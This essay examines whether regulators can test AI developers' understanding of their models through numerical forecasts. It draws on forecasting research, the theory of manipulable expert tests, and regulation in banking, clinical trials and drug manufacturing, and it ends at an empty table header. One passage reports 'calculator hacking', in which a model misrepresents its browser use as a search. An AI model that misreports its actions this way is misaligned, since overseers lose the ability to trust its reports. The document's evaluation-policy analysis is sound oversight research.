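Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used a small set of test queries to forecast the risk from the worst query in a much larger set. They estimated the probability that each test query would produce a harmful answer, even when the model normally refused. They then fitted a line to the ten riskiest queries, on a suitable scale, and extended it to the larger set. Working from 900 queries to 90,000, their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried,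 the method underestimated the worst query's risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler baseline that fitted a standard distribution to all the queries.

The method assumes that users will send the same kinds of queries as testers. It needs no theory of why the model gives a harmful answer, so a developer who doesn't understand the model could run it as well as one who does. The same is true of the most ambitious project so far, OpenAI's deployment simulation, described by Williams and colleagues. OpenAI takes recent conversations with an old model, removes the last reply and has the new model write its own. Automated graders count how often the new replies show each kind of misbehaviour, and OpenAI uses these rates as forecasts. After release, it runs the same graders on real conversations.

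OpenAI used a simulation to forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues fixed the forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the outcomes, and they used software updated after the release. For rates that changed by at least a factor of 1.5, in categories where they could compare the two methods, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual difficult test prompts.

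A much simpler baseline, which assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, was harder to beat. It did about as well overall, and the simulation was more accurate in only 11 of the 20 categories. The simulation was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5. Its worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. OpenAI forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues trace most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product.

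The typical error was much smaller. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several models, and says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. OpenAI has continued to use the method. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, the system card for that model reports a simulation covering more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

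These forecasts are among the best candidates for mandatory disclosure, because they are numerical and outsiders with access to the later data could check them. But they come from running the model, which Turner's test forbids. A regulator could treat a simulation as another baseline and ask developers to say where it will be wrong, and why. The regulator could also run a rough simulation itself, using public conversations. When Williams and colleagues replaced OpenAI's private conversations with a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44.

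The regulator would also have to set the conditions under which forecasts are tested. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, perhaps partly because OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions. A developer that can change those instructions after submitting a forecast can push the outcome towards what it predicted.

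### Forecasting the effects of training

Predicting what a change in training will do is closer to the working definition of understanding, and forecasters do much worse at it. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models to follow one value at a time, using 49 values drawn from Anthropic's published principles, and measured how each change affected the model's adherence to 66 values. They then tested how well various methods could predict these side effects.

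Predictions based on comparing written descriptions of the values had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with the actual effects. The best methods, which compared the model's internal activity when it applied each value, reached 0.45, out of a possible 0.89 for methods of this type. A regulator would want this kind of gap, because a good writer who had only the published principles would do little better than chance, while someone who examined the model would do better, though still not well. However, Liu and colleagues found that different models represented the values in very similar ways, so a developer might get much of the benefit by examining somebody else's model.

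*From Data to Behavior* (2026) tried to predict the unintended effects of training data before training. In one test, its method forecast a rate of 23.2% for an unwanted behaviour, and the actual rate after training was 63.4%. Methods that searched the data for suspicious words or meanings forecast zero. A rule that required accuracy to within a few percentage points would have failed every method in that comparison, including the one that detected the problem. That method would have passed a rule that required only a clear improvement on the baselines.

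## Can a forecaster who knows nothing pass anyway?

The shortcuts described so far all use some knowledge, such as base rates or the behaviour of a similar model. Economic theorists have proved that even a forecaster who knows nothing about the process can pass many natural tests almost every time, if they know how the examiner will grade the forecasts. The proofs depend on assumptions that a regulator testing an AI model can often avoid, so they are most useful for showing which tests not to write.

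### Calibration

If a weather forecaster is calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days they give a 30% chance of rain. In their survey *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (2011) quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock on pundits who were optimistic about markets and world politics. The pundits gave a 65% chance to rosy scenarios that came true only 15% of the time, which is a good reason to distrust them.

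Good calibration is much weaker evidence of expertise than a good Brier score, since someone who knows only the average outcome can be well calibrated. Foster and Hart (2023), in *Calibeating*, therefore recommend judging expertise by the Brier score.

In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about weather can become calibrated, whatever the weather does, by choosing some forecasts at random. The randomness is essential because an adversary who controlled the weather and could work out each forecast in advance could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise.

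Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, recalls that several journals turned the paper down without review because the result "cannot be true". His own proof is short:

1. Treat forecasting as a game of fixed length against a "rainmaker", who chooses the weather each day, possibly at random, after seeing all earlier forecasts and weather. The forecaster may use only multiples of 10%, so each player has a finite number of possible plans.
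2. Suppose the forecaster knew the rainmaker's plan. It could work out the true chance of rain each day and announce the nearest multiple of 10%. Rounding would cause an error of at most 5 percentage points. Over enough days, luck would add at most about 5 more.
3. The forecaster doesn't know the plan, but the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, makes this unnecessary. In a finite game where players may randomise, a player who has a good reply to each of the opponent's plans also has one randomised plan that does as well against all of them.
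4. Some randomised plan therefore keeps the expected error within 10 points against every rainmaker, and so against ordinary weather too.

The third step is surprising because this kind of reasoning usually fails. As Hart points out, every child has a mother, but no one is the mother of all children. He also shows that *N*³ forecasts are enough to guarantee an expected error of at most 1/*N*, so 1,000 forecasts guarantee at most 10 percentage points and a million guarantee at most 1. A developer that filed 20 forecasts a year couldn't rely on this guarantee, but a regulator couldn't learn much about calibration from 20 forecasts either.

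### The impossibility theorems

A regulator might respond by replacing calibration with a harder test. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that this doesn't help under the following assumptions:

- In each period, the forecaster gives a probability for the next outcome after seeing all the earlier ones.
- The test uses only these forecasts and the outcomes, and gives a verdict after a fixed number of periods.
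- The forecaster knows the test and may randomise.
- Any process at all could be producing the outcomes, and whatever it is, an expert who reports its true probabilities passes with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is a small number such as 0.05.

Under these assumptions, a forecaster with no knowledge of the process has a randomised strategy that passes with probability at least 1 − ε on every possible sequence of outcomes. If experts always have at least a 95% chance of passing, the ignorant forecaster does too, so the test's separation can't exceed 5 percentage points.

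The proof uses another game, in which nature chooses the process. Suppose nature tosses a coin to choose between a 90% and a 10% chance of rain tomorrow. Before the toss, the overall chance of rain is 50%, and one day's weather can't show whether nature used this lottery or a process in which the chance really is 50%. A test that passes every truthful expert must usually pass someone who says 50% when that is the truth, so it must usually pass the same forecast here. The same reasoning applies to any lottery, because a lottery over processes is itself a process. So for each lottery, the forecaster has a reply that usually passes, and a more general minimax theorem implies that one strategy works whatever nature does.

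In *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) removed the deadline, so their test can run forever, but any failure must come after a finite time. The test must also be future-independent, which means that if a forecaster fails at some point, anyone who had made the same forecasts up to then would fail too. An ignorant forecaster can pass such a test with probability arbitrarily close to 1 − ε. Shmaya extended the result to practically any test that uses only period-by-period forecasts and outcomes.

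A forecaster who knows the odds with which the regulator will choose among several tests can treat them as one known test. Keeping the test secret helps only if the forecaster doesn't know those odds. In that case it can't be sure of passing, because Olszewski and Sandroni show that no strategy can pass all such tests at once.

A requirement to beat a baseline forecaster can fail in the same way. *Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) considers a test that passes forecasters if the actual outcomes were more likely under their forecasts than under the baseline's. Suppose the test has ten yes-or-no questions, and the baseline treats all 1,024 patterns of answers as equally likely. A forecaster who knows nothing can pick one pattern at random, declare it impossible and give each of the others a probability of 1/1,023. This forecaster beats the baseline unless the chosen pattern occurs, and so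 has a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of passing, whatever the answers turn out to be.

The cheat wins by a tiny margin, so the regulator should require a large one. It could require the outcomes to be at least 20 times as likely under the developer's forecasts as under the baseline's. Under the baseline's probabilities, the expected value of that ratio is at most 1, whatever the developer forecasts. A developer with no information beyond the baseline would therefore expect to pass at most one time in 20.

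An informed developer will also usually fail when the truth is close to the baseline. Stewart (2009), in *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, finds a similar trade-off. In his test, the examiner starts with beliefs about which processes are likely, and the experts who wrongly fail are those whose probabilities the examiner would soon have learned from the data anyway. This drawback is acceptable in a disclosure rule as long as the regulator treats a near tie with the baseline as no evidence either way.

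### Questions with clear answers

The theorems assume that the examiner can't rule out any process in advance. Pomatto works out how much the examiner must be able to rule out for a test to work. His condition involves an observer who doesn't know which of the allowed processes is the real one and forecasts by averaging over them. A reliable test exists if, for some way of weighting the average, the observer's forecast is far from every allowed process. The best test then compares the forecaster with that observer, which is a theoretical argument for using baselines.

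A regulator can create this situation by choosing its questions. It could run the model privately and keep only prompts that trigger a certain behaviour at least 90% of the time or at most 10% of the time. The developer would have to say which type each prompt is and could not answer "50%". Suppose the regulator selects 20 prompts, tossing a coin to decide the type of each, then runs each once and passes any developer whose predictions match at least 15 outcomes. An informed developer would pass about 99% of the time and a guesser about 2% of the time. However, this test omits prompts on which the model behaves inconsistently, and some of those may be dangerous.

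Restricting the possible answers also allows a contract that an uninformed expert would refuse. In *Contracts and uncertainty*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2007) proved that no contract can do this if every probability is possible. In their example, an expert names the probability of an event and is paid according to what happens. An expert who says 0% or 100% gains 1.1 if right and loses 0.4 if wrong. An ignorant expert can choose between these two answers by tossing a coin, for an expected gain of 0.35 whether or not the event occurs. The contract is this generous because it must also attract an expert who knows that the probability is exactly 50%, and who expects to gain only 0.1.

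In *Only Valuable Experts Can Be Valued*, Babaioff, Blumrosen and colleagues (2011) question whether that last expert is worth hiring. They show that a contract can attract informed experts and deter uninformed ones if the set of possible probabilities meets certain conditions on convexity. A set of probabilities is convex if it contains every average of its members, so the set "at least 90% or at most 10%" is not convex because it leaves out 50%. With that set, a contract could pay 1 for a correct call and charge 2 for a wrong one. An expert who is right 90% of the time expects to gain 0.7, while someone tossing a coin expects to lose 0.5 whatever the outcome.

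Developers can't decline a legal duty, but a legislature could offer lighter duties to those who volunteer for such a test and pass. This would deter developers who know they don't understand their model. Those who wrongly believe they do would still volunteer, and most would fail.

Developers may also need time to study a new model. *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2012) lets the expert name a date by which they will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies. An uninformed expert can't game this test if the examiner accepts only theories of a kind that experts can learn from data. *Redeeming Falsifiability?* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2023) also finds that paying experts by results can separate the informed from the uninformed if the informed can gather more information. This assumption fits developers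 better than those of the older theoretical models, because developers can keep experimenting on their own models.

### Rival forecasters

A regulator could also ask an outside forecaster the same questions. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) proposes a test based on the occasions when one expert said, say, 40% and another said 30%. The event can't have happened both 40% and 30% of the time on those occasions, so if the experts disagree in this way often enough, at least one will fail. A true expert passes no matter what the others do. If a true expert is present, a false one fails for all but a small set of possible processes, in a technical sense of "small".

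Al-Najjar and Weinstein's *Comparative Testing of Experts* (2008) explains why a rival makes such a difference. The impossibility proof works because nobody can distinguish nature's lottery from its average, but a rival expert who knows the lottery's result can. In the rain example, this expert says 90% or 10%, and over many days will clearly outperform someone who always says 50%.

Comparing two forecasters is much less useful if neither is informed. Foster and Vohra report that false experts, working independently, can pass a test meant to identify the one who knows the truth. Feinberg and Stewart offer a stricter test that two ignorant experts will almost never both pass, but it also fails some true experts. A developer also faces a known test again if it knows its rival's method and how the regulator will compare them.

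The regulator should therefore collect both sets of forecasts sealed and at the same time, and give the outsider enough access to the model to become informed. It would be a bad sign if the developer lost to an outsider who had a month with the model. The regulator would learn much less from seeing the developer beat an outsider who had seen only published benchmarks.

### Forecasts of what didn't happen

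Olszewski and Sandroni's 2008 theorem doesn't cover tests that require a complete theory in advance, with a forecast for every possible history. Such a theory includes statements like "if it rains tomorrow, the chance of rain the next day is 80%", and the test can use them even if tomorrow is dry. Theorists have built tests of this kind that an ignorant forecaster can't reliably pass. These tests are impractical for weather, partly because, according to Foster and Vohra, an ignorant forecaster may take an extremely long time to fail. Also, if tomorrow is dry, nobody can check the forecast that assumed rain against an outcome.

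A regulator can do the equivalent with a model by restarting a conversation and changing an earlier message. It could require the developer to submit forecasts for many branching conversations, and could then choose which branches to run.

In theory, limits on computing power could also stop an ignorant forecaster from passing. Foster and Vohra describe a test in which the outcomes spell out a large number and then its possible factors. Forecasters fail if they gave a low probability to a correct factorisation that then appears. The test is quick to run, but an ignorant forecaster could be sure of passing only by factoring large numbers, which is thought to be infeasible. A regulator shouldn't rely on this, because frontier developers have enormous computing power and few questions about a model are known to be as hard as factoring. But Foster and Vohra draw a useful lesson from it, to be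 sceptical when a very complicated forecaster passes a simple test. A regulator might therefore ask more questions of a developer whose forecasts come from a second neural network than of one who can derive them in a page of reasoning.

### Running the model again

The theorems fit weather well because each day happens once. A regulator with access to a fixed version of a model can run the same prompt 1,000 times, each in a new session, and measure the probability of a refusal to within about 3 percentage points. Olszewski and Sandroni say that if an examiner knew the outcomes were independent and followed the same probabilities, it could learn the process from the data without an expert's help. The regulator would still need the developer's forecasts to test whether the developer understands the model, and it can mark them against probabilities it has already measured. The impossibility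 proof no longer works because, after 1,000 runs, the regulator can easily tell a 90% refusal rate from a 50% one.

The regulator should also collect every forecast before it reveals any result. Strategies that guarantee calibration depend on correcting for past errors. For a simple test that compares the average forecast with how often the event occurred, Olszewski and Sandroni give a strategy that anyone could follow, in which the forecaster says 100% when past forecasts have been too low on average, 0% when they have been too high, and 50% when they match. A developer who must submit all its forecasts at once has no past errors to correct. This doesn't disadvantage an informed developer, because earlier results don't affect a model that starts each session from scratch.

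Repetition works only for narrow questions. Foster and Vohra note that a few independent draws don't remove the difficulty if each draw is an endless sequence, because one can join them into a single sequence. Running a model a thousand times will show how often it refuses a request, but no feasible number of runs would reveal the probability of every possible long answer.

Some important forecasts concern events that happen only once. For example, the EU code asks developers to estimate when their models will reach the next tier of risk. The regulator can't repeat such events, and developers see how earlier forecasts turned out before making new ones. A good calibration record on these forecasts would therefore be poor evidence of understanding, and the regulator would do better to compare the forecasts with sealed ones from informed outsiders.

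A real developer that doesn't understand its model is harder to catch than the ignorant forecaster theorists describe, because it can run the model as often as the regulator can and measure the answers in advance. The regulator therefore also needs to ask about changes to the model that the developer hasn't yet tried.

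## Which industries have made firms prove they understand what they run?

Banks with large trading businesses have faced a kind of prediction test since the late 1990s. Regulators let them use their own models to calculate how much capital they need, and check the models' forecasts against actual results daily. Drug regulators give similar freedom to manufacturers that can show how their process affects the product. Two other sets of rules require less. American supervisors make the largest banks plan for their own failure, and medical journals make researchers register a trial's main outcome before they know the result.

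### A loss limit that should fail on 1% of days

Value-at-risk, or VaR, is a forecast of how much a bank could lose on the shares, bonds and other assets its traders hold. If a bank puts its one-day VaR at €10 million with 99% confidence, it expects to lose more than €10 million on only one trading day in a hundred.

Banks gain from making this forecast too low, because a lower VaR means they must keep less of their shareholders' money available to absorb losses. In 1996 the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that sets international standards, introduced a check called backtesting. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) set out the method, and the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* contains a later version, which works like this:

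1. At the end of each day, the bank calculates its VaR for the next day.
2. It compares that figure with the next day's actual profit or loss, and also with the profit or loss it would have made by keeping exactly the same positions.
3. Each loss larger than the VaR counts as an exception. The bank counts exceptions separately for the two comparisons and reports the higher total.
4. The supervisor looks at the latest 250 trading days, which is about a year. A correct model should produce two or three exceptions.
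5. Up to four exceptions put the bank in the green zone, five to nine in the amber zone, and ten or more in the red zone.

The supervisor multiplies the capital charge from the bank's model by 1.5 in the green zone, by 1.7 after five exceptions and by 2 after ten. The worst result adds a third to the charge, and the supervisor may also bar the bank from using the model.

The Committee chose the zones with a standard probability calculation. If a bank breaks its limit with probability *p* each day, and the days are independent, the chance of exactly *k* exceptions is:

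P(*k*) = 250! ÷ (*k*! × (250 − *k*)!) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

For a correct model, *p* is 0.01. The chances of zero, one, two, three and four exceptions are 8.1%, 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4%, which add up to 89.2%. A correct model therefore falls outside the green zone by chance 10.8% of the time. If the bank's chance of breaking its limit is really 2% a day, it has a 43.9% chance of staying in the green zone. The table uses the probabilities in the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*.

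| How often losses really exceed the limit | Green zone | Amber zone | Red zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of days (correct model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | under 0.1% |
| 2% of days | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% of days | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 5% of days | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

If a green result counts as a pass, a correct model passes 45 percentage points more often than one that fails on 2% of days, and a pass only about doubles the odds that the model is correct. Compared with a model that fails on 3% of days, the gap is 76 points, and a pass multiplies the odds by seven.

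A longer test would do better. Over 1,000 days, with a cut-off of 15 exceptions, about 8% of correct models would fail and about 10% of models that break their limit on 2% of days would pass. But 1,000 trading days is four years, and by then the bank may have replaced both the model and most of its positions. AI developers replace their models much faster, so a regulator can't wait for one result a day and would need many forecasts about the same model at once.

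The Committee admitted in 1996 that no single cut-off would catch the bad models without also failing many good ones. In the middle zone, it therefore put the burden of proof on the bank, which faces the higher charge unless it can show that its model is sound. Banks must also explain every exception. The 1996 text lists the likely explanations, including plain errors (a computer "dividing by 250 when it should be dividing by 225"), a model that lacks detail, trades made during the day, and bad luck. A supervisor can check a claim of bad luck by asking for the results of separate trading units and seeing whether the exceptions all come from one of them.

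The current text has a small rule that would be easy to copy. If the bank can't calculate its VaR or its result for a day, that day counts as an exception. Under New York City's hiring law, by contrast, an employer that published nothing looked just like one the law didn't cover.

### Passing a backtest without much understanding

The easiest way to pass a backtest is to forecast losses that are too high. In *Do Banks Overstate Their Value-at-Risk?*, Christophe Pérignon, Zi Yin Deng and Zhi Jun Wang (2008) examined 7,354 trading days at Canada's six largest banks. Losses would have exceeded accurate forecasts on about 74 of those days, but they exceeded the banks' forecasts on only two. A supervisor who looked only at that count would have thought the models excellent, even though they overstated the risk.

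Still, this caution raised banks' capital charges, which increase with VaR. Banks therefore have a reason to avoid overstating risk as well as understating it. An AI developer faces no similar penalty for vagueness when it writes that a risk "may be moderate".

The backtest also doesn't compare a bank's forecasts with a baseline, though it could. Jeremy Berkowitz and James O'Brien (2002), in *How Accurate Are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?*, compared the forecasts of six large American banks with those of a simple statistical model that used each bank's past profits and losses but no information about what it owned. The banks' own forecasts, which drew on detailed knowledge of their positions, were no better. A bank could therefore have passed the official test without knowing which of its positions were dangerous, though the banks may have known this from their detailed models.

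### What backtesting missed in 2007 and 2008

A bank's backtesting zone depends on how often its losses exceed the limit, not on the size of the excess. A bank that exceeds a €10 million limit four times in a year stays in the green zone whether it loses €11 million each time or €1 billion. The 1996 framework called for supervisors to worry more about large excesses, but the number of exceptions determined the capital charge.

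VaR models also estimate tomorrow's risk from past prices. Before the financial crisis the recent past had been calm, so the models produced low limits and the banks had few exceptions. A clean record up to mid-2007 was good evidence of how a model performed in calm markets, but almost no evidence of how it would perform in the crisis. The Basel Committee had partly anticipated this in 1996, when it wrote that no VaR model would be "immune from this type of problem".

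Some of the worst positions did not appear in the VaR figures. In 2007 the Swiss bank UBS lost about $18.7 billion on investments linked to American housing, and it explained how in its *Shareholder Report on UBS's Write-Downs* (2008). It held large amounts of the top-rated slices of mortgage-backed securities. For many of them it had bought protection against only the first few percent of losses, but its risk systems treated them as fully hedged, so they added nothing to VaR. They also caused no exceptions while mortgage prices were stable, so a backtest couldn't have revealed the mistake. A supervisor could have found it by asking what would happen to these holdings if house prices fell by a fifth.

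Britain's bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), says in *CP9/26* (2026) that capital requirements for market risk "proved insufficient to absorb losses". The original framework allowed supervisors, in extraordinary circumstances, to excuse a bank whose exceptions all came from one sudden change in markets. This is statistically fair, because ten exceptions with a single cause are weaker evidence against a model than ten with separate causes. But it makes the test weakest when conditions are new, which is when an AI regulator would most want to know whether the developer understands its model.

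### Does the model explain the day's result?

After the crisis, the Committee rewrote its rules for trading risk and added the profit-and-loss attribution test, which comes much closer to measuring understanding. A bank's traders usually value their positions with detailed pricing models, while its risk department uses a simplified model with fewer inputs because it has to run many scenarios. The test checks whether the simplified model can account for each trading desk's profits and losses.

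At the end of each trading day, both systems calculate how much the desk would have gained or lost from that day's market moves if its positions had not changed. Suppose a desk holds bonds issued by small companies, and the risk model includes the general level of company bond yields but nothing about individual companies. If one company's bonds collapse, the traders' system might show a loss of €2 million and the risk model no loss. A few such days won't matter, but if the two results differ often, the risk model is missing something that affects the desk's results.

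The bank compares the two series over 250 days with two statistics. The Spearman correlation measures how closely the two series agree in ranking the days from worst to best, with 1 for perfect agreement. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic compares the distributions of results without matching them by day. If the desk lost more than €1 million on 20% of days, but the risk model shows such losses on only 7%, the gap at that amount is 0.13. The statistic is the largest such gap across all amounts.

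| Zone | Spearman correlation | Largest gap | Consequence under the Basel standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | above 0.80 | and below 0.09 | The desk may use the bank's model |
| Amber | neither green nor red | neither green nor red | The desk may use the model but pays a surcharge |
| Red | below 0.70 | or above 0.12 | The desk must use the regulators' standard formula |

A desk in the red zone can't return to the bank's model until it is back in the green zone and has met its backtesting limits for 12 months. Those limits are loose, allowing 12 exceptions a year for 99% VaR and 30 for 97.5% VaR. If the desks that pass both tests account for less than 10% of a bank's market risk capital, the whole bank loses the right to use its model.

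Each statistic can catch failures that the other misses. A model that shows half the desk's real gains and losses every day ranks the days correctly, so its correlation is 1. But if the results follow a normal distribution, the largest gap is about 0.16, and the desk fails. Shuffling the dates of the desk's real results would produce no gap but a correlation near zero. The rules also limit one obvious way of cheating. A bank may correct the risk model's data when the two systems merely use different suppliers or take prices at different times of day, but it may not adjust the traders' data to match the risk model's.

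A simplified model can pass the test if it is good enough for its purpose, a standard similar to the one in Elgin's account of understanding. The banking rules apply the same idea to the model's inputs. Under the current British rules, a bank may include a risk factor in its main model only if it has enough real prices for it, normally either at least 24 in a year with no long gaps or at least 100 in a year. Otherwise, the bank must hold extra capital for that factor.

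The attribution test has a serious weakness, though, because the bank produces both series. If the traders' pricing models are wrong in the same way as the risk model, the two series will agree. The test might have caught the missing mortgage positions at UBS once their prices began to move, but it would not have caught a pricing error that both systems shared. It also covers only days that have already happened, so a risk model could reproduce every result of a quiet year and still provide little information about a crash.

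### Why the new test isn't yet binding

Banks have complained that the attribution test fails good models. The PRA reports that they doubt it can tell good alignment from poor in some situations, and that they are particularly concerned about the correlation. Hedging is a likely reason. Suppose a risk model's daily figure differs from the traders' by a random error of about €1 million. On a desk whose results typically vary by €10 million a day, the correlation is about 0.99. On a carefully hedged desk whose results vary by only €1 million, the same error reduces it to about 0.69, which is in the red zone. The desk with less risk therefore fails, even though the model is equally accurate in euros on both desks.

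Regulators have responded by postponing the consequences. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/…* (2026), adopted on 4 June, banks would calculate the test until the end of 2029, but failing it during that time would not affect their capital. According to the European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules*, this takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. In Britain, the new model rules begin in 2028, and the PRA proposed in June to lengthen the test's non-binding period from one year to three. American regulators published a proposal in March that would require prior approval for each desk and quarterly tests that include profit-and-loss attribution, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2026). The industry body ISDA (2026) was still pressing for changes to the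 American proposal at the end of July.

The European Commission gives two reasons for its decision. The first is that desks have struggled to pass the test even where the failure "may not necessarily be linked to model deficiencies", which is a good reason to collect more data before punishing anyone. The second is that other jurisdictions have not made the test binding, so European banks would be at a disadvantage. This has nothing to do with whether the test works, and AI developers could make the same argument about any country that adopts a demanding disclosure rule before its rivals.

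Few banks want to take the attribution test. The PRA calls the number of firms that had planned to use their own models "surprisingly small". *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (Wood, 2026) reports that Bank of Montreal and UBS, which already operate under the new rules, chose the standard formula. *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* (Bautzer, 2026) finds that the European relief has so far done little to change this. The test is only part of the explanation, because the extra capital for rarely traded risk factors also makes models less attractive. But a firm that gains little by proving it understands its risks will probably take the easier option.

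### Plans for a bank's own failure

Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the largest banks operating in the United States have had to file resolution plans, often called living wills. Each plan must describe how the bank could go through bankruptcy quickly without bringing down the rest of the financial system. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) review the plans. If both agencies find a plan not credible and the bank doesn't fix it, they can impose tighter capital rules, limit the bank's growth and eventually make it sell businesses.

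In August 2014 the FDIC and the Federal Reserve criticised the plans that 11 large banks had written for their own failure. The plans relied on unrealistic or poorly supported assumptions about how customers, trading partners and other regulators would behave in a crisis, and the banks had not made, or even identified, the changes that an orderly failure would require. The FDIC declared the plans not credible, but the Federal Reserve did not join the finding, so the penalties did not apply.

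In April 2016 the agencies went further and jointly rejected the plans of five of the eight most important American banks: Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo. The FDIC alone rejected Goldman Sachs's plan, and the Federal Reserve alone rejected Morgan Stanley's. Four of the five banks fixed the faults by December. Wells Fargo did not, so the agencies barred it from setting up new international banking units or buying non-bank companies until it fixed them the following spring.

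The plans improved, and the banks did too in some ways. They simplified their legal structures, placed cash in the subsidiaries that would need it, and changed contracts so that trading partners couldn't immediately cancel derivatives with a failing bank. In their 2017 and 2019 reviews, the agencies found weaknesses but none serious enough to reject a plan. In June 2024, they still found faults in how four of the eight banks planned to wind down their derivatives. Only the FDIC considered Citigroup's faults serious enough to make its plan not credible.

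It is hard to say how much of this reflects understanding. Unlike the Nimrod's safety case, the banks' plans had readers at the agencies with the time to study them and the power to send them back. That seems to have worked, though slowly. But none of the eight banks has failed since, so nobody has been able to compare a plan with an actual bankruptcy. The nearest case abroad isn't encouraging. When Credit Suisse collapsed in 2023, the Swiss authorities arranged a takeover by UBS instead of carrying out the resolution plan they had prepared. Banks also learn what their reviewers want to read after several rounds of comments, which may partly explain why the plans got better.

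### Naming the outcome before the trial

A clinical trial may measure deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and a dozen other things. If the researchers can choose the main outcome afterwards, they have a good chance of finding one on which the drug appears to work. Registration prevents this, in principle, by making them name the main outcome publicly in advance. The American registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and from 2005 leading medical journals refused to publish trials that were not registered before patients enrolled.

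In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin looked at 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same American public institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) reported a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later (8%).

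The fall is far too large to be due to chance, but registration may not have caused all of it. The study compared two periods and had no group of similar unregistered trials after 2000. Ordinary care for heart patients improved over these decades, which left new treatments less to add, and researchers may have found the most effective drugs early. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some other explanations. The share of trials that compared a treatment with a placebo had not changed, and industry sponsorship made no difference to the results. The strongest hint that registration contributed is that 12 of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on some outcome other than the main one, and some of those might have been presented as successes without registration.

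Researchers still switch outcomes when nobody checks. Sylvain Mathieu and colleagues (2009), in *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials*, found that 46 of 147 adequately registered trials (31%) had a different main outcome in the published paper from the one registered. The switch favoured a significant result in 19 of the 23 cases where its effect could be judged. Ben Goldacre and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked 67 trials in five leading journals and wrote to the journals about the 58 that had misreported their outcomes. The journals published 23 of the letters.

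Registration doesn't test understanding, since a researcher can register a sensible outcome with no idea whether the drug will work. But it makes other tests meaningful by preventing forecasters from later changing what their forecast was about. Registration also depends on regulators knowing that a test took place. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, point out that regulators can easily know this with drugs, because a company must register a new drug with the FDA while studying it, and trials involve hospitals and outside scientists. An AI developer can privately run an evaluation many times, then register a forecast for the next run. A rule on registered predictions would therefore have to give regulators access to the developer's testing logs, or use test questions that the developer has never seen.

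### Freedom to change a process you understand

Drug manufacturers traditionally had to fix the details of their production process when a regulator approved a medicine. Later changes to important settings could need new approval, even if they were harmless. The guideline Q8, *Pharmaceutical Development* (2009), offers an alternative. It was issued by the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree on common standards.

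The alternative is the design space, a set of combinations of ingredients and process settings that the manufacturer has shown will produce a good medicine. Suppose a company makes tablets that must dissolve within 30 minutes, and their dissolving time depends on the moisture of the powder and the temperature at which it dries. Testing each factor separately, the company might find that any moisture from 1% to 3% works at 50°C and any temperature from 45°C to 60°C works at 2% moisture. But the tablets might still fail at 60°C and 3% moisture. Under Q8, a list of separately tested ranges therefore doesn't count as a design space. The company has to show how the settings interact, and if it ran the experiments on small equipment, it has to explain why the results apply to full-scale production.

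If the regulator approves the design space, the manufacturer may operate anywhere within it without further approval, because moving within it does not count as a change. Moving outside it requires the normal approval process. Proposing a design space is optional, and a company can keep fixed settings instead. Q8 ties the amount of flexibility to the level of scientific knowledge in the application, not the volume of data.

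A design space is the closest match to the part of the working definition about what would change a model's behaviour. An AI developer might show that its model keeps refusing dangerous requests across a stated range of fine-tuning data, system instructions and tools, and could then release any version within that range without a new report. Developers would have to demonstrate the visibility into their own models that is assumed in the EU code.

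The comparison has limits. A tablet process has perhaps a dozen important settings, and a laboratory can measure in an afternoon whether the tablets dissolve. A model can vary in far more ways, and harmful behaviour is harder to define and measure. A rich developer could also map some of this variation by testing thousands of combinations without knowing why any of them works. That hardly matters in drug manufacturing, where the goal is good tablets, but a regulator testing understanding would again need to ask about combinations the developer hasn't tried.

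### Who asks, who fails and what a pass is worth

| Regime | Who sets the question | What counts as failure | What a pass earns |
|---|---|---|---|
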